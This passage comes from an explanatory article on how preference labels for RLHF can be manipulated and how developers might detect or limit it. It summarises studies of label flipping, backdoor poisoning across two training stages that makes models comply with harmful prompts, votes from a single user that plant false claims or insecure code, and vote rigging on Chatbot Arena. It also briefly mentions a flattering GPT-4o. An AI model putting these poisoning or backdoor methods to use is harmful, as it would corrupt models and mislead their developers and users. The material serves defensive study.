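Flipping fewer labels often weakened the attack. With 30% fewer flips, Phi-3.5-mini's answers on HH-RLHF grew only half as much. On Llama 2 13B with PKU-SafeRLHF, however, the attack had a larger effect with fewer flips, which the theory doesn't predict.

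The original attack needed to flip 5% of HH-RLHF's labels, or about 8,000. The dataset's 115 annotators compared 160,800 pairs, an average of about 1,400 each, so the attack needed as many flips as five or six annotators' total labels. With 30% fewer flips, about four annotators' labels would be enough. But real annotators can flip only the labels on pairs they receive, while this attacker could choose from the whole dataset. The attack also only made answers longer, which is much easier to teach a model than a specific false belief.

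### When a few flips cannot be enough

An attacker may also want a result that flipping a few labels cannot produce. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out conditions under which an attack must fail. "Offline" means that the developer trains on a fixed collection of preference pairs. Their proofs cover a log-linear model, which bases its choices on a weighted sum of fixed features and is much simpler than a chatbot.

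Each label pushes the model in some direction during training. In a log-linear model, flipping a label changes that push by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. To make training settle on the attacker's target, these changes must cancel the pull that the honest labels exert there. One flip can cancel at most 2β, where β is a constant that the developer chooses, so:

number of flips ≥ pull of the honest labels / 2β

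If the pull is 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. A target further from what the model would learn from honest labels usually has a stronger pull against it, so the attacker needs more flips.

Fifty flips may not be enough, because they can push in different directions. Yang and colleagues describe this with a number called coherence, which is 0 if all the pushes are at right angles and 1 if at least two of them lie along the same line. If no single flip has a push larger than B, the combined push of K flips is at most:

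B × √(K + coherence × K × (K − 1))

For 100 flips with B = 1, this gives 10 at a coherence of 0, about 33 at 0.1, and 100 at 1. If the pull of the honest labels exceeds this value, no choice of 100 flips can reach the target exactly. Varied training pairs therefore make some attacks impossible. But coherence depends on the two most similar pairs in the dataset, so even one near-duplicate can raise it close to 1 and make this guarantee much weaker. Yang and colleagues also give a second condition that doesn't use coherence. Both conditions only identify cases where an attack cannot work, so a dataset that fails them isn't necessarily open to attack.

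The researchers used comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They chose labels to flip, 7 out of 50 pairs in one test and 10 out of 401 in another, and defined the attacker's target by the effect of those flips. Their algorithms then had to find the flips. On the same 50 pairs, both algorithms found all seven. The retrained model's distance from a cleanly trained one was 0.224 on the researchers' measure, about 19 times its distance from the model trained on the intended flips.

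The experiment's setup therefore guaranteed that an attack was possible. The experiment shows that an attacker who knows the data and the model can find the right labels to flip, but it doesn't show that seven flips would be enough for a target of the attacker's own choosing. Seven flips in 50 pairs is also 14% of the labels, far more than one rater among a hundred would normally supply. Kusaka and colleagues show how an attacker might use fewer flips, while this study gives developers a way to rule out some attacks. Neither result is guaranteed to hold for a full-sized chatbot.

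### Two weak attacks can add up

Developers usually train a language model on example answers before they use preference pairs, and an attacker might interfere at both stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a signal that the attacker chose. The attacker has to alter prompts as well as labels, so an ordinary rater who only picks between answers could not carry out this attack.

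The researchers used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, they replaced about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the signal. Later preference training on clean data reduced this to almost zero, and a developer who tested the model at that point could reasonably have concluded that the problem was gone.

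The effect of flipping labels only in the preference stage depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, flipping 2% of the pairs made the smallest model comply with every harmful request containing the signal. If the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples, flipping 1% of the pairs produced nearly the same result. With a separate reward model, flipping 5% of its labels had no meaningful effect on the chatbot, but the backdoor returned when the researchers also used the poisoned refusal examples.

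The failed attack on the reward model is good news for developers who control their first-stage data. The combined result is less reassuring, because different suppliers often provide the data for each stage, and a rater who can't do damage alone might revive a backdoor that someone else planted. In the tests on reward models, however, both attacks used the same signal, so the two people would have to agree to use the same one.

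### One user's feedback

Users can steer a chatbot without access to its training data if the developer trains on their feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Andreas and colleagues tested whether one user could plant a false claim using only prompts and votes. Earlier tests, including the 2024 benchmark PoisonBench, gave the attacker direct control over the answers in the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker had to get the model to produce the false claim and then upvote it.

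The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a mix of the attacker's feedback and ordinary preference data. They measured how often the model gave a false statement a higher probability than an acceptable one.

| What the attacker tried to plant | Attacker's votes | Ordinary items | Before or without the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the version |
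| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure computer code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

For the code test, the last two columns show how often the model preferred the insecure version. When the researchers wrote the training examples about the animal directly, the figure was 97%, so limiting the attacker to prompts and votes weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

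The financial news results are the most useful for judging the risk at a larger scale. Five times as much ordinary feedback lowered the attack's success rate only from 85% to 73%. Honest users usually outvote an attacker when they judge the same item, but here they were rating answers about other things, so in the terms of the table of flips, the attacker cast every vote on the false news.

The ordinary data was also unusually weak at counteracting the attack. Zephyr had already trained on it, and the researchers expected it to have little further effect. Real feedback about the same company or animal might counteract the attack much more strongly. The attacker's items also made up a large share of the data, 9% even in the test with 10,000 ordinary items. A popular chatbot may receive millions of votes, and the experiment doesn't show whether a thousand malicious ones would still have an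 effect.

It is also easier to make a model prefer one prepared statement over another than to make a chatbot bring up the false claim unprompted. The false news already scored about a third before any attack, which Hilel and colleagues attribute to the model's weakness. Their tests covered one model, one training method and a few false claims. A 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effects also appear with a second training method, direct preference optimisation.

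### Honest votes on altered images

Some attackers could alter the answers without changing the votes or the prompts. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, studied this in models that generate images. Their attacker contributes pairs of images for other people to compare. One image looks normal to a person, but the software that turns images into numbers for the reward model represents it as containing something else. Annotators honestly prefer that image, and the reward model learns to give the hidden content higher scores.

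The trained image models then produced that content when a prompt contained a particular subject. The attack succeeded in up to 96.88% of cases on two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, though this was the best result across several goals and isn't typical. The attacker also had to know which image-reading software the developer used, which is realistic if the software is public but much less so if the developer keeps it private.

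Duan and colleagues argue that gold items and rater reliability scores wouldn't catch such images, because the annotators make no mistakes. This is convincing about the annotators, but it's uncertain whether an attacker could get the images into a real dataset. The researchers assume access to the crowd workforce and say they can't verify that assumption. They also didn't test whether a language model that replaces human judges would prefer the altered images.

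More image models may now be exposed to steering through labels, because more of them learn from preferences. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 popular models released since mid-2023. None had reported preference training before May 2025, but every model released from August 2025 onward with a public technical report had used it.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all the votes. It doesn't train models on these votes, but a developer can steer a model by training it on them or by using the rankings to choose between versions.

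An attacker who wants to favour a particular model has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) did this with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models it tested. It then simulated dishonest voting on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes. The simulated attacker voted only when the chosen model seemed to be one of the two being compared.

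| Model and change in rank | Dishonest votes | Prompts the attacker had to submit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version), 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A few votes can change the order of neighbouring models with nearly equal scores on the leaderboard, as they can with contested pairs. The attacker needed far more prompts than votes because the site picks models at random and the one the attacker wanted rarely came up. Casting about a thousand votes is therefore much harder than it sounds, since a site can notice someone who submits tens of thousands of prompts.

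*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can improve their model's ranking without waiting for it to appear. All the scores come from one calculation, so a vote between two other models can help a third. If a rival sits just above the attacker's model, a vote against the rival lowers its score, and the attacker's model may overtake it.

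They report that hundreds of such votes can improve a model's rank. With 20,000 new votes, their method raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for voting only on the chosen model. They count every comparison as a vote, so their vote counts correspond to the first study's prompt counts. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place. In the first simulations, the attacker always knew which models had written the answers. When the attacker knew this for only half of the comparisons, the method still raised the model in that test by 4 to 6 places.

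Both teams ran their attacks away from the live leaderboard and warned its operators in August and September 2024. Arena already blocked some bots, limited how fast people could vote, looked for suspicious users and discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. After working with the first team, the operators began adding logins and CAPTCHAs. They stated in the first paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a successful attempt might well have gone unnoticed.

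### How realistic are these attacks?

The studies of label flips assume attackers with far more access than most real attackers would have. Kusaka and colleagues' attacker sees every label and can change any of them, while a rater at a labelling firm sees a small part of the data and often doesn't know which model it will train. An employee of the firm, or someone who broke into its systems, would have access much closer to the assumed attacker's. The user-feedback attack needs the least access, but it works only if the developer trains on that feedback without removing the suspicious part.

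That condition is hard for outsiders to check. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may already have filters that would stop their attack. They didn't test the attack against a filter, so their result describes an unprotected system. The Arena studies are more informative about defences because they consider some, although a simulation can't reproduce how the site's operators would react to a sudden run of odd votes.

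The largest language model in these experiments has 13 billion parameters and dates from 2023. False labels might be less likely to change a larger model's answer to a question it reliably gets right, or the larger model might learn the attacker's pattern from fewer examples. The experiments don't show which is true, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current commercial chatbots.

None of these studies documents a deliberate attack on a deployed model through its labels. The contractor's unconfirmed story would be an example only if the bad labels reached a released model. The flattering version of GPT-4o isn't a clear example either, because the clicks could all have come from ordinary users who liked being flattered.

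Some training also avoids preference labels. A developer can reward a model for solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing code that passes a set of tests, and flipped preference labels don't affect that reward. Sanderson and colleagues leave out GRPO, a method that developers often use for this kind of training, because they consider it robust to poisoned preferences in their setting. But Duan and colleagues' attack also worked with a version of GRPO that took its scores from a poisoned reward model. The automatic check provides the protection, not the training method, and only if nobody tampers with the tests or the answer key. Automatic checks also don't help with the bakery question, because no program can check whether the user needed encouragement or a warning.

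## Telling mistakes, honest dissent and manipulation apart

Without an automatic check for pairs like the bakery one, a developer who suspects that someone is slanting the labels has to look for other signs. Some checks can start with the first label, while others need every annotator's vote or a trained reward model.

| Check | What the developer needs | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Items with answers fixed in advance | Annotators who get too many wrong |
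| Repeated items | The same items shown twice to the same person | Annotators who change their answers |
| Comparison with other annotators | Several people's labels for each item | Annotators who often disagree with the rest |
| Automatic search for wrong labels | The finished labels and a trained model | Labels that conflict with the model's predictions |
| Inspection of the reward model | A reward model trained on the labels | Preference pairs that teach something unwanted |

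### Gold items

Gold items are harder to find for preference pairs than for images, because two careful people can prefer different answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe an annotator who judges a pair carefully with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of careful annotators would choose A, then:

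P(she chooses A) = θ × p + (1 − θ) × 0.5

On the bakery pair, p is 0.6, so an annotator who is always careful chooses A 60% of the time, and one who is never careful chooses it 50% of the time. Telling them apart would take well over a hundred such pairs. On pairs like the Canberra one, the figures are about 100% and 50%, so ten pairs are enough. With a pass mark of eight out of ten, an annotator who picks at random passes about 5% of the time, and one who gets 95% of such items right passes 99% of the time.

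Liu and colleagues therefore recommend gold items that have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. In their experiments on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, these items revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional attention checks did.

Such gold items separate careless annotators from careful ones. They rarely flag honest dissenters, because hardly anyone dissents on them. They are also weak against manipulation, because an attacker who wants to slant contested pairs like the bakery one can answer every easy item honestly, without needing to know which ones are gold.

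An attacker who wants to teach a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia needs to know which items are gold. She may be able to find out, because workers recognise gold items that come from a small pool and keep reappearing, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a method that disguises gold items from people who control several accounts. But the developer still has to keep making new gold items, and good ones are expensive.

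A developer can also pay a bonus to annotators who pass the test. Liu and colleagues prove that this has slowly diminishing returns, because annotators adjust their effort to the test. The developer's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 / √(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 100 to 400 items cuts the loss by a little more than half. The bonus gives careless annotators a reason to improve, but an attacker can also earn it by answering easy items honestly.

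### Repeated items

If an annotator sees an item again after she has forgotten it, a one-off misclick will usually show up as a changed answer. Suppose she chooses A with probability q each time. Her two answers match with probability:

match rate = q² + (1 − q)²

The match rate is 100% if she always chooses A, 82% if q is 0.9, 52% if q is 0.6 and 50% if she picks at random. Someone who leans slightly towards encouragement therefore has almost the same match rate as someone who isn't reading. The check also can't distinguish a careful annotator who chooses A 90% of the time from one who is certain of A but clicks at random on every fifth item, because both have a 90% chance of choosing A in Liu and colleagues' formula.

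Repeated items are better at identifying settled opinions, but those opinions may not be honest. An annotator who prefers frank advice will choose it both times, and so will an attacker who wants to slant the model towards it. Cox's anonymous contractor described two kinds of sabotage, choosing answers at random and deliberately choosing the worst one. Repeated items would probably reveal the random choices but not the deliberate ones.

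### Most flagged people may be innocent

If several people label each item, a developer can score each annotator by how often they agree with the others, or by the accuracy that the Dawid-Skene algorithm estimates for them. Neither method works for a dataset such as HH-RLHF, which has only one annotator per prompt.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators manipulate their labels, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. On average, it flags 9 manipulators and 49.5 other annotators, so only about 15% of the people flagged are manipulators.

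| Manipulators among 1,000 annotators | Share of others wrongly flagged | People flagged | Manipulators among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 51 | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | 58 | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 19 | 48% |
| 100 | 5% | 135 | 67% |

A second test helps if it wrongly flags different people from the first. With the same error rates and independent errors, it would leave about eight manipulators and two or three other people flagged. But if the 49 or so innocent people were flagged because they have unusual opinions, another test of agreement will flag them all again, and the share of manipulators among those flagged will stay at about 14%.

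Dismissing everyone on the list would therefore remove mostly innocent people and could change the labels. In PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent annotators reportedly reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Reviewing the flagged annotators' work and asking them about it would be more sensible.

### Why agreement is a poor test of honesty

Agreement tests tend to flag the same innocent people because they measure which answer someone favours, not why. Suppose that on pairs like the bakery one, 60% of annotators always prefer encouragement and 40% always prefer frankness. An honest annotator who prefers frankness agrees with about 40% of her colleagues, and so does an attacker who votes for frankness to slant the model. An attacker who votes for encouragement agrees with about 60%, and so looks more reliable than the honest dissenter.

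Even an attacker with an unpopular goal can keep her score high. If she answers gold items honestly and changes only one label in twenty, her agreement with others falls by at most 5 percentage points. The agreement rates of two careful annotators could easily differ by that much.

Collusion can even make an attacker's accounts look more reliable than honest annotators. Suppose ten accounts label the same pairs, and one person controls four of them and gives the same answer from each. If the six honest annotators agree with each other on 60% of pairs and with the attacker on 50%, each attacker account averages 67% agreement with the other nine accounts, while each honest annotator averages 56%.

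| Account | Average agreement with the other nine |
|---|---|
| Attacker's | (3 × 100% + 6 × 50%) / 9 = 67% |
| Honest annotator's | (5 × 60% + 4 × 50%) / 9 = 56% |

Weighting votes by estimated accuracy can make this worse, because it treats the attacker's four accounts as independent evidence. If the estimates are 0.8 for each of those accounts and 0.7 for each honest annotator, the attacker's total weight is 4 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 5.5. The six honest annotators' total is 6 × ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 5.1, so they are outvoted by one person.

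A developer can look for collusion directly. One method in *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* groups accounts that answer alike, then uses gold items to decide which groups are fraudulent. The gold items are necessary because honest people with the same training or views also answer alike. But if the colluders answer the gold items correctly, the developer cannot tell from the labels whether a group of similar accounts belongs to one person.

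### Finding labels copied from a chatbot

Annotators who copy their answers from the same chatbot have much the same effect as colluders, even if they have never met. Detectors of AI-written text can't help when the answer is only "A" or "B". Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) instead look for agreement between annotators that a language model's answers can't explain. Their method, described in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, doesn't require knowing any correct answers.

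The developer first has a language model answer the same questions as the annotators and groups the questions by its answer. Within each group, an annotator gains a point if she agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on a question. She loses a point if her answer matches the colleague's answer to a different question in the group. Her score is the average of these points.

For example, take 100 pairs on which the model prefers A. As in the example for Cohen's kappa, two careful annotators each choose A on 70 of them and agree on 80. Their answers to two different pairs would match 58% of the time by chance, so they score 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. An annotator who copies the model chooses A on all 100. She matches a careful colleague 70% of the time, whether they judge the same pair or different pairs, so she scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. Plain agreement would have given her 70%, not far below the careful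 annotators' 80%, and would have given two people who both copied the model 100%.

Real datasets don't record which annotators cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated the original annotators as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Some of these cheaters copied a language model, some answered at random, and some gave the dataset's most common label on 90% of items. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for telling honest annotators from cheaters when the copied model was GPT-4, averaged over different mixtures.

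| Task | Plain agreement | Dawid-Skene | Agreement corrected for chance | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference pairs | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new method was only slightly better than chance-corrected agreement on comments, but it was much better on preference pairs. Its 10th-percentile score on preference pairs was 0.77, compared with 0.43 or less for the other three methods, which tended to rank cheaters above honest annotators in their worst tenth of tests. The older methods did well when few annotators copied a model, and Dawid-Skene was often better when all the cheaters answered at random or repeated the most common label.

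Some of the original annotators still scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these annotators may have had difficult items or may have cheated too. The developer also needs to use roughly the same model as the cheaters. If it isn't clear which one they used, Zhang and colleagues propose testing several and keeping each annotator's lowest score. The method usually beat chance-corrected agreement even when the model answered only half of the items, which keeps the cost down.

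Their guarantee covers annotators who copy or guess on some items and answer the rest honestly. An annotator who forms her own opinion and then deliberately mixes it with a language model's can escape detection. The method may also fail on tasks where language models are much better than people. The experiments used only five models, including GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, which are now old.

A high score doesn't prove that an annotator is honest, because two colluders who follow a rule unrelated to the model's answers will agree with each other far more often than they would by chance. An honest annotator who happens to share the model's taste will score close to zero.

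Developers can also try to prevent copying. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, had 720 people summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 27.6% of the summaries came from a language model without restrictions. The figure fell to 15.9% when they asked people not to use one and showed the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy it as text. But the request also lowered the share of important keywords in summaries that people apparently wrote themselves. Blocking copy and paste also removes pasted text as useful evidence of copying. The estimates are out of date now that chatbots can read images. An annotator who only has to choose between two answers also doesn't need to paste anything back.

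### Searching for wrong labels

After labelling, a developer can train a model and look for labels that conflict with its predictions. Researchers often test such methods by inserting artificial errors into a dataset, so that they know where the errors are. Penquitt and colleagues instead treated the differences between the old and new labels of their four object-detection datasets as real errors.

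They tested three dedicated methods. Loss inspection flags labels with an unusually high training penalty, while ObjectLab and MetaDetect compare predicted boxes with the existing ones in other ways. They also tried simply listing every predicted box that had no match in the original labels, starting with the detector's most confident predictions. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Loss inspection | ObjectLab | MetaDetect | Ranking by confidence |
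|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 22.9 | 36.9 | 24.3 | 59.3 |
| COCO | 19.2 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 43.5 |
| Pascal VOC | 9.6 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 44.1 |
| Cityscapes | 26.0 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 34.2 |

The simple ranking performed best on every dataset. On COCO, 38% of the boxes it flagged were real errors, and it found 51% of all errors. Reviewing every unmatched box would have found 98% of the errors, but would have meant checking almost 50 boxes for each one. These scores are somewhat inflated because Penquitt and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each method its best F1, which a developer couldn't do without the corrected labels.

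Penquitt and colleagues conclude that methods that did well on artificial errors struggle with real ones. The low scores support the claim about real errors, but the test didn't include artificial errors, so the size of any gap is unknown. A gap is plausible because a randomly deleted box often belongs to an obvious object, while people tend to overlook small or partly hidden ones.

Many of the "errors" also come from the change of policy, since the test counted objects that the original annotators had deliberately left out. A detector that has learned the original policy won't flag these objects as errors. Grounding DINO, the detector used for the confidence ranking, had not trained on KITTI's labels, which may partly explain why the ranking did so well on KITTI.

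A reviewer can use such a search to decide where to look, but it doesn't show whether someone forgot to label a car, followed an older rule or left the car out on purpose. For the bakery pair, a confident prediction of "encouragement" would make both an honest vote for frankness and a malicious one look wrong.

### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model's scores don't show what it has learned to reward. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the model's internal activity and traced it to particular preference pairs. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs.

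They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity down into many separate features. Theirs had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. A feature might respond to insults, for example, or to refusals of illegal requests. For each feature they compared its total strength in chosen answers, h⁺, with its total strength in rejected answers, h⁻:

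feature score = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how closely the highest-scoring features related to safety, and the researchers kept 32. They called a feature "safe" if it was stronger in chosen answers and "unsafe" if it was stronger in rejected ones. To score a preference pair, they subtracted the strength of the unsafe features from that of the safe ones in each answer, adjusted for length, and then subtracted the rejected answer's result from the chosen answer's. A low score suggests the label rewards unsafe behaviour.

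Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retraining raised the smaller model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 4% at random gave scores of 93.0 for the smaller model and 94.3 for the larger. Scores on ordinary chat didn't fall. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% worked less well, which Shi and colleagues attribute to losing rare but informative cases. The improvements are small and need confirmation on other datasets. With random removal, the smaller model's score varied between 91.2 and 93.0 depending on how much was removed.

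The researchers' examples show that the score can make correct or debatable labels look suspicious. In one pair, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen answer suggests dark descriptions, while the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning. The label is plainly right, but the pair scores −1.39. In another pair, a user wants to turn a copyrighted cartoon into an animated image for personal use. The chosen answer explains how and mentions the legal doubt, and the rejected one refuses. Reasonable people could disagree about this label, yet at −3.94 the pair looks more suspicious than one in which the chosen answer explains how to misuse someone's personal information (−2.28).

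Inspection can therefore show what a model would learn from a set of labels, whoever supplied them. This makes it more useful than measuring agreement when all the annotators share a bias or an attacker labels the gold items correctly. But someone must decide which features are unwanted, and inspection doesn't show whether a pair's label came from a mistake, a different opinion or an attack. It also depends on most labels being sound. If attackers controlled most of the relevant pairs, their preferred behaviour would be stronger in the chosen answers and would count as "safe".

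### Cleaning the data without knowing the right answers

It is hard to tell whether this cleaning removes the right labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), which compares cleaning methods for preference data, notes that there is no true answer to check a preference label against. So it judges each method by how well a model trained on the cleaned data behaves, and finds that the results vary with the dataset, the model and the training method. A better-behaved model is a good reason to use a cleaning method, but it doesn't show that the discarded labels were mistakes, because they may have been honest opinions that lowered the model's score.

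Some methods, including COBRA, a 2025 framework against malicious feedback, rely on consensus or other statistics across the data. Shi and colleagues warn that such criteria can overlook unusual but valuable labels.

A developer can also keep all the labels and correct for errors in training. If annotators flip a share e of labels at random, the true share for A can be calculated from the recorded one:

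true share = (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e)

Correcting for random errors makes a model more robust to careless labelling, but it can strengthen a targeted attack. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the correction restores a recorded share of 0.58 for the encouraging bakery answer to 0.6. But if an attacker changed the original 0.6 to 0.4, the same correction gives (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.375, which is even further from the truth.

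### Limiting the damage without finding anyone

Since no check reliably identifies manipulators, it makes sense to limit how much any one annotator can influence the labels. Random assignment stops annotators from choosing which pairs they label. Suppose 10 of 100 annotators collude and five randomly chosen people label each pair. The colluders will have a majority on only about 0.7% of pairs, so they can rarely overturn a unanimous honest view. But at least one of them will vote on about 42% of pairs, and a single vote can decide the label when the honest annotators are split. The main drawback is that annotators can't choose subjects they know well, so the developer needs either a pool in which everyone is qualified for every item or a separate pool for each subject.

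A cap on the number of labels per person means that a large attack needs more people. The length attack on HH-RLHF needed about 8,000 flips, so a cap of 500 labels would raise the number of annotators required from five or six to at least 16. But the developer would also have to recruit and train about 340 annotators for the whole dataset instead of 115. The cap also requires identity checks, because otherwise one person could open 16 accounts.

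These figures are arithmetic, not test results, because Kusaka and colleagues' attacker faced neither restriction.

Extra votes on contested items reduce each person's influence where it matters most. One vote in five can move a soft label by 20 percentage points, but one in 16 can move it by only about 6. If a project collects five votes on each of 10,000 pairs at $0.50 a vote, it spends $25,000. Eleven more votes on the most contested 30% would add $16,500, compared with $55,000 for all pairs. Penquitt and colleagues improved their soft labels by collecting 11 additional votes on ambiguous objects, so the method is practical at scale. They didn't test it against attackers, however, and it fails if the additional voters come from the attacker's accounts. It also doesn't make an honest 55 to 45 split any less close.

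Developers can hold back user feedback until someone has examined it. A delay of a few weeks would give them time to notice that one account has upvoted the same false claim hundreds of times, and paid raters could judge a sample of the answers again. Developers would have to pay the raters and would learn more slowly from users' complaints. Hilel and colleagues didn't test their attack against this kind of review. A delay also wouldn't have removed flattery that ordinary users sincerely liked, so a developer may prefer to use thumbs-up clicks only to find conversations worth reviewing.

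### Records of who labelled what

Many of these checks are impossible if the dataset contains only the final label. For each vote, a developer can also record a code for the annotator, the date, the version of the labelling policy, and whether the interface suggested an answer. Suppose the bakery chatbot's policy was "choose the answer you like better" until 1 March and "prefer frank advice" after that. A vote for encouragement is a valid opinion on 20 February but breaks the rule on 5 March, and the two votes look the same if the policy version isn't recorded.

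If the developer later discovers a manipulator, it can use the codes to find all of that person's labels. It must still remove them and retrain the model, which has already learned from them. Storing the records is cheap by comparison. The greater drawback is the risk to annotators' privacy, since years of votes on political or religious questions can reveal a great deal about a person. The developer should keep names separate from the codes and limit who can connect them.

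Published datasets often lack such records. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, found that recent dataset papers describe their annotators rarely and inconsistently. Of the four earlier documentation schemes they compared, only BetterBench covered both the annotators' guidelines and quality checks. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, point out that version histories can also be missing. Winata and colleagues propose using language models to score how well a dataset paper documents such details. This could encourage researchers to publish more details, although a well-documented dataset can still contain bad labels.
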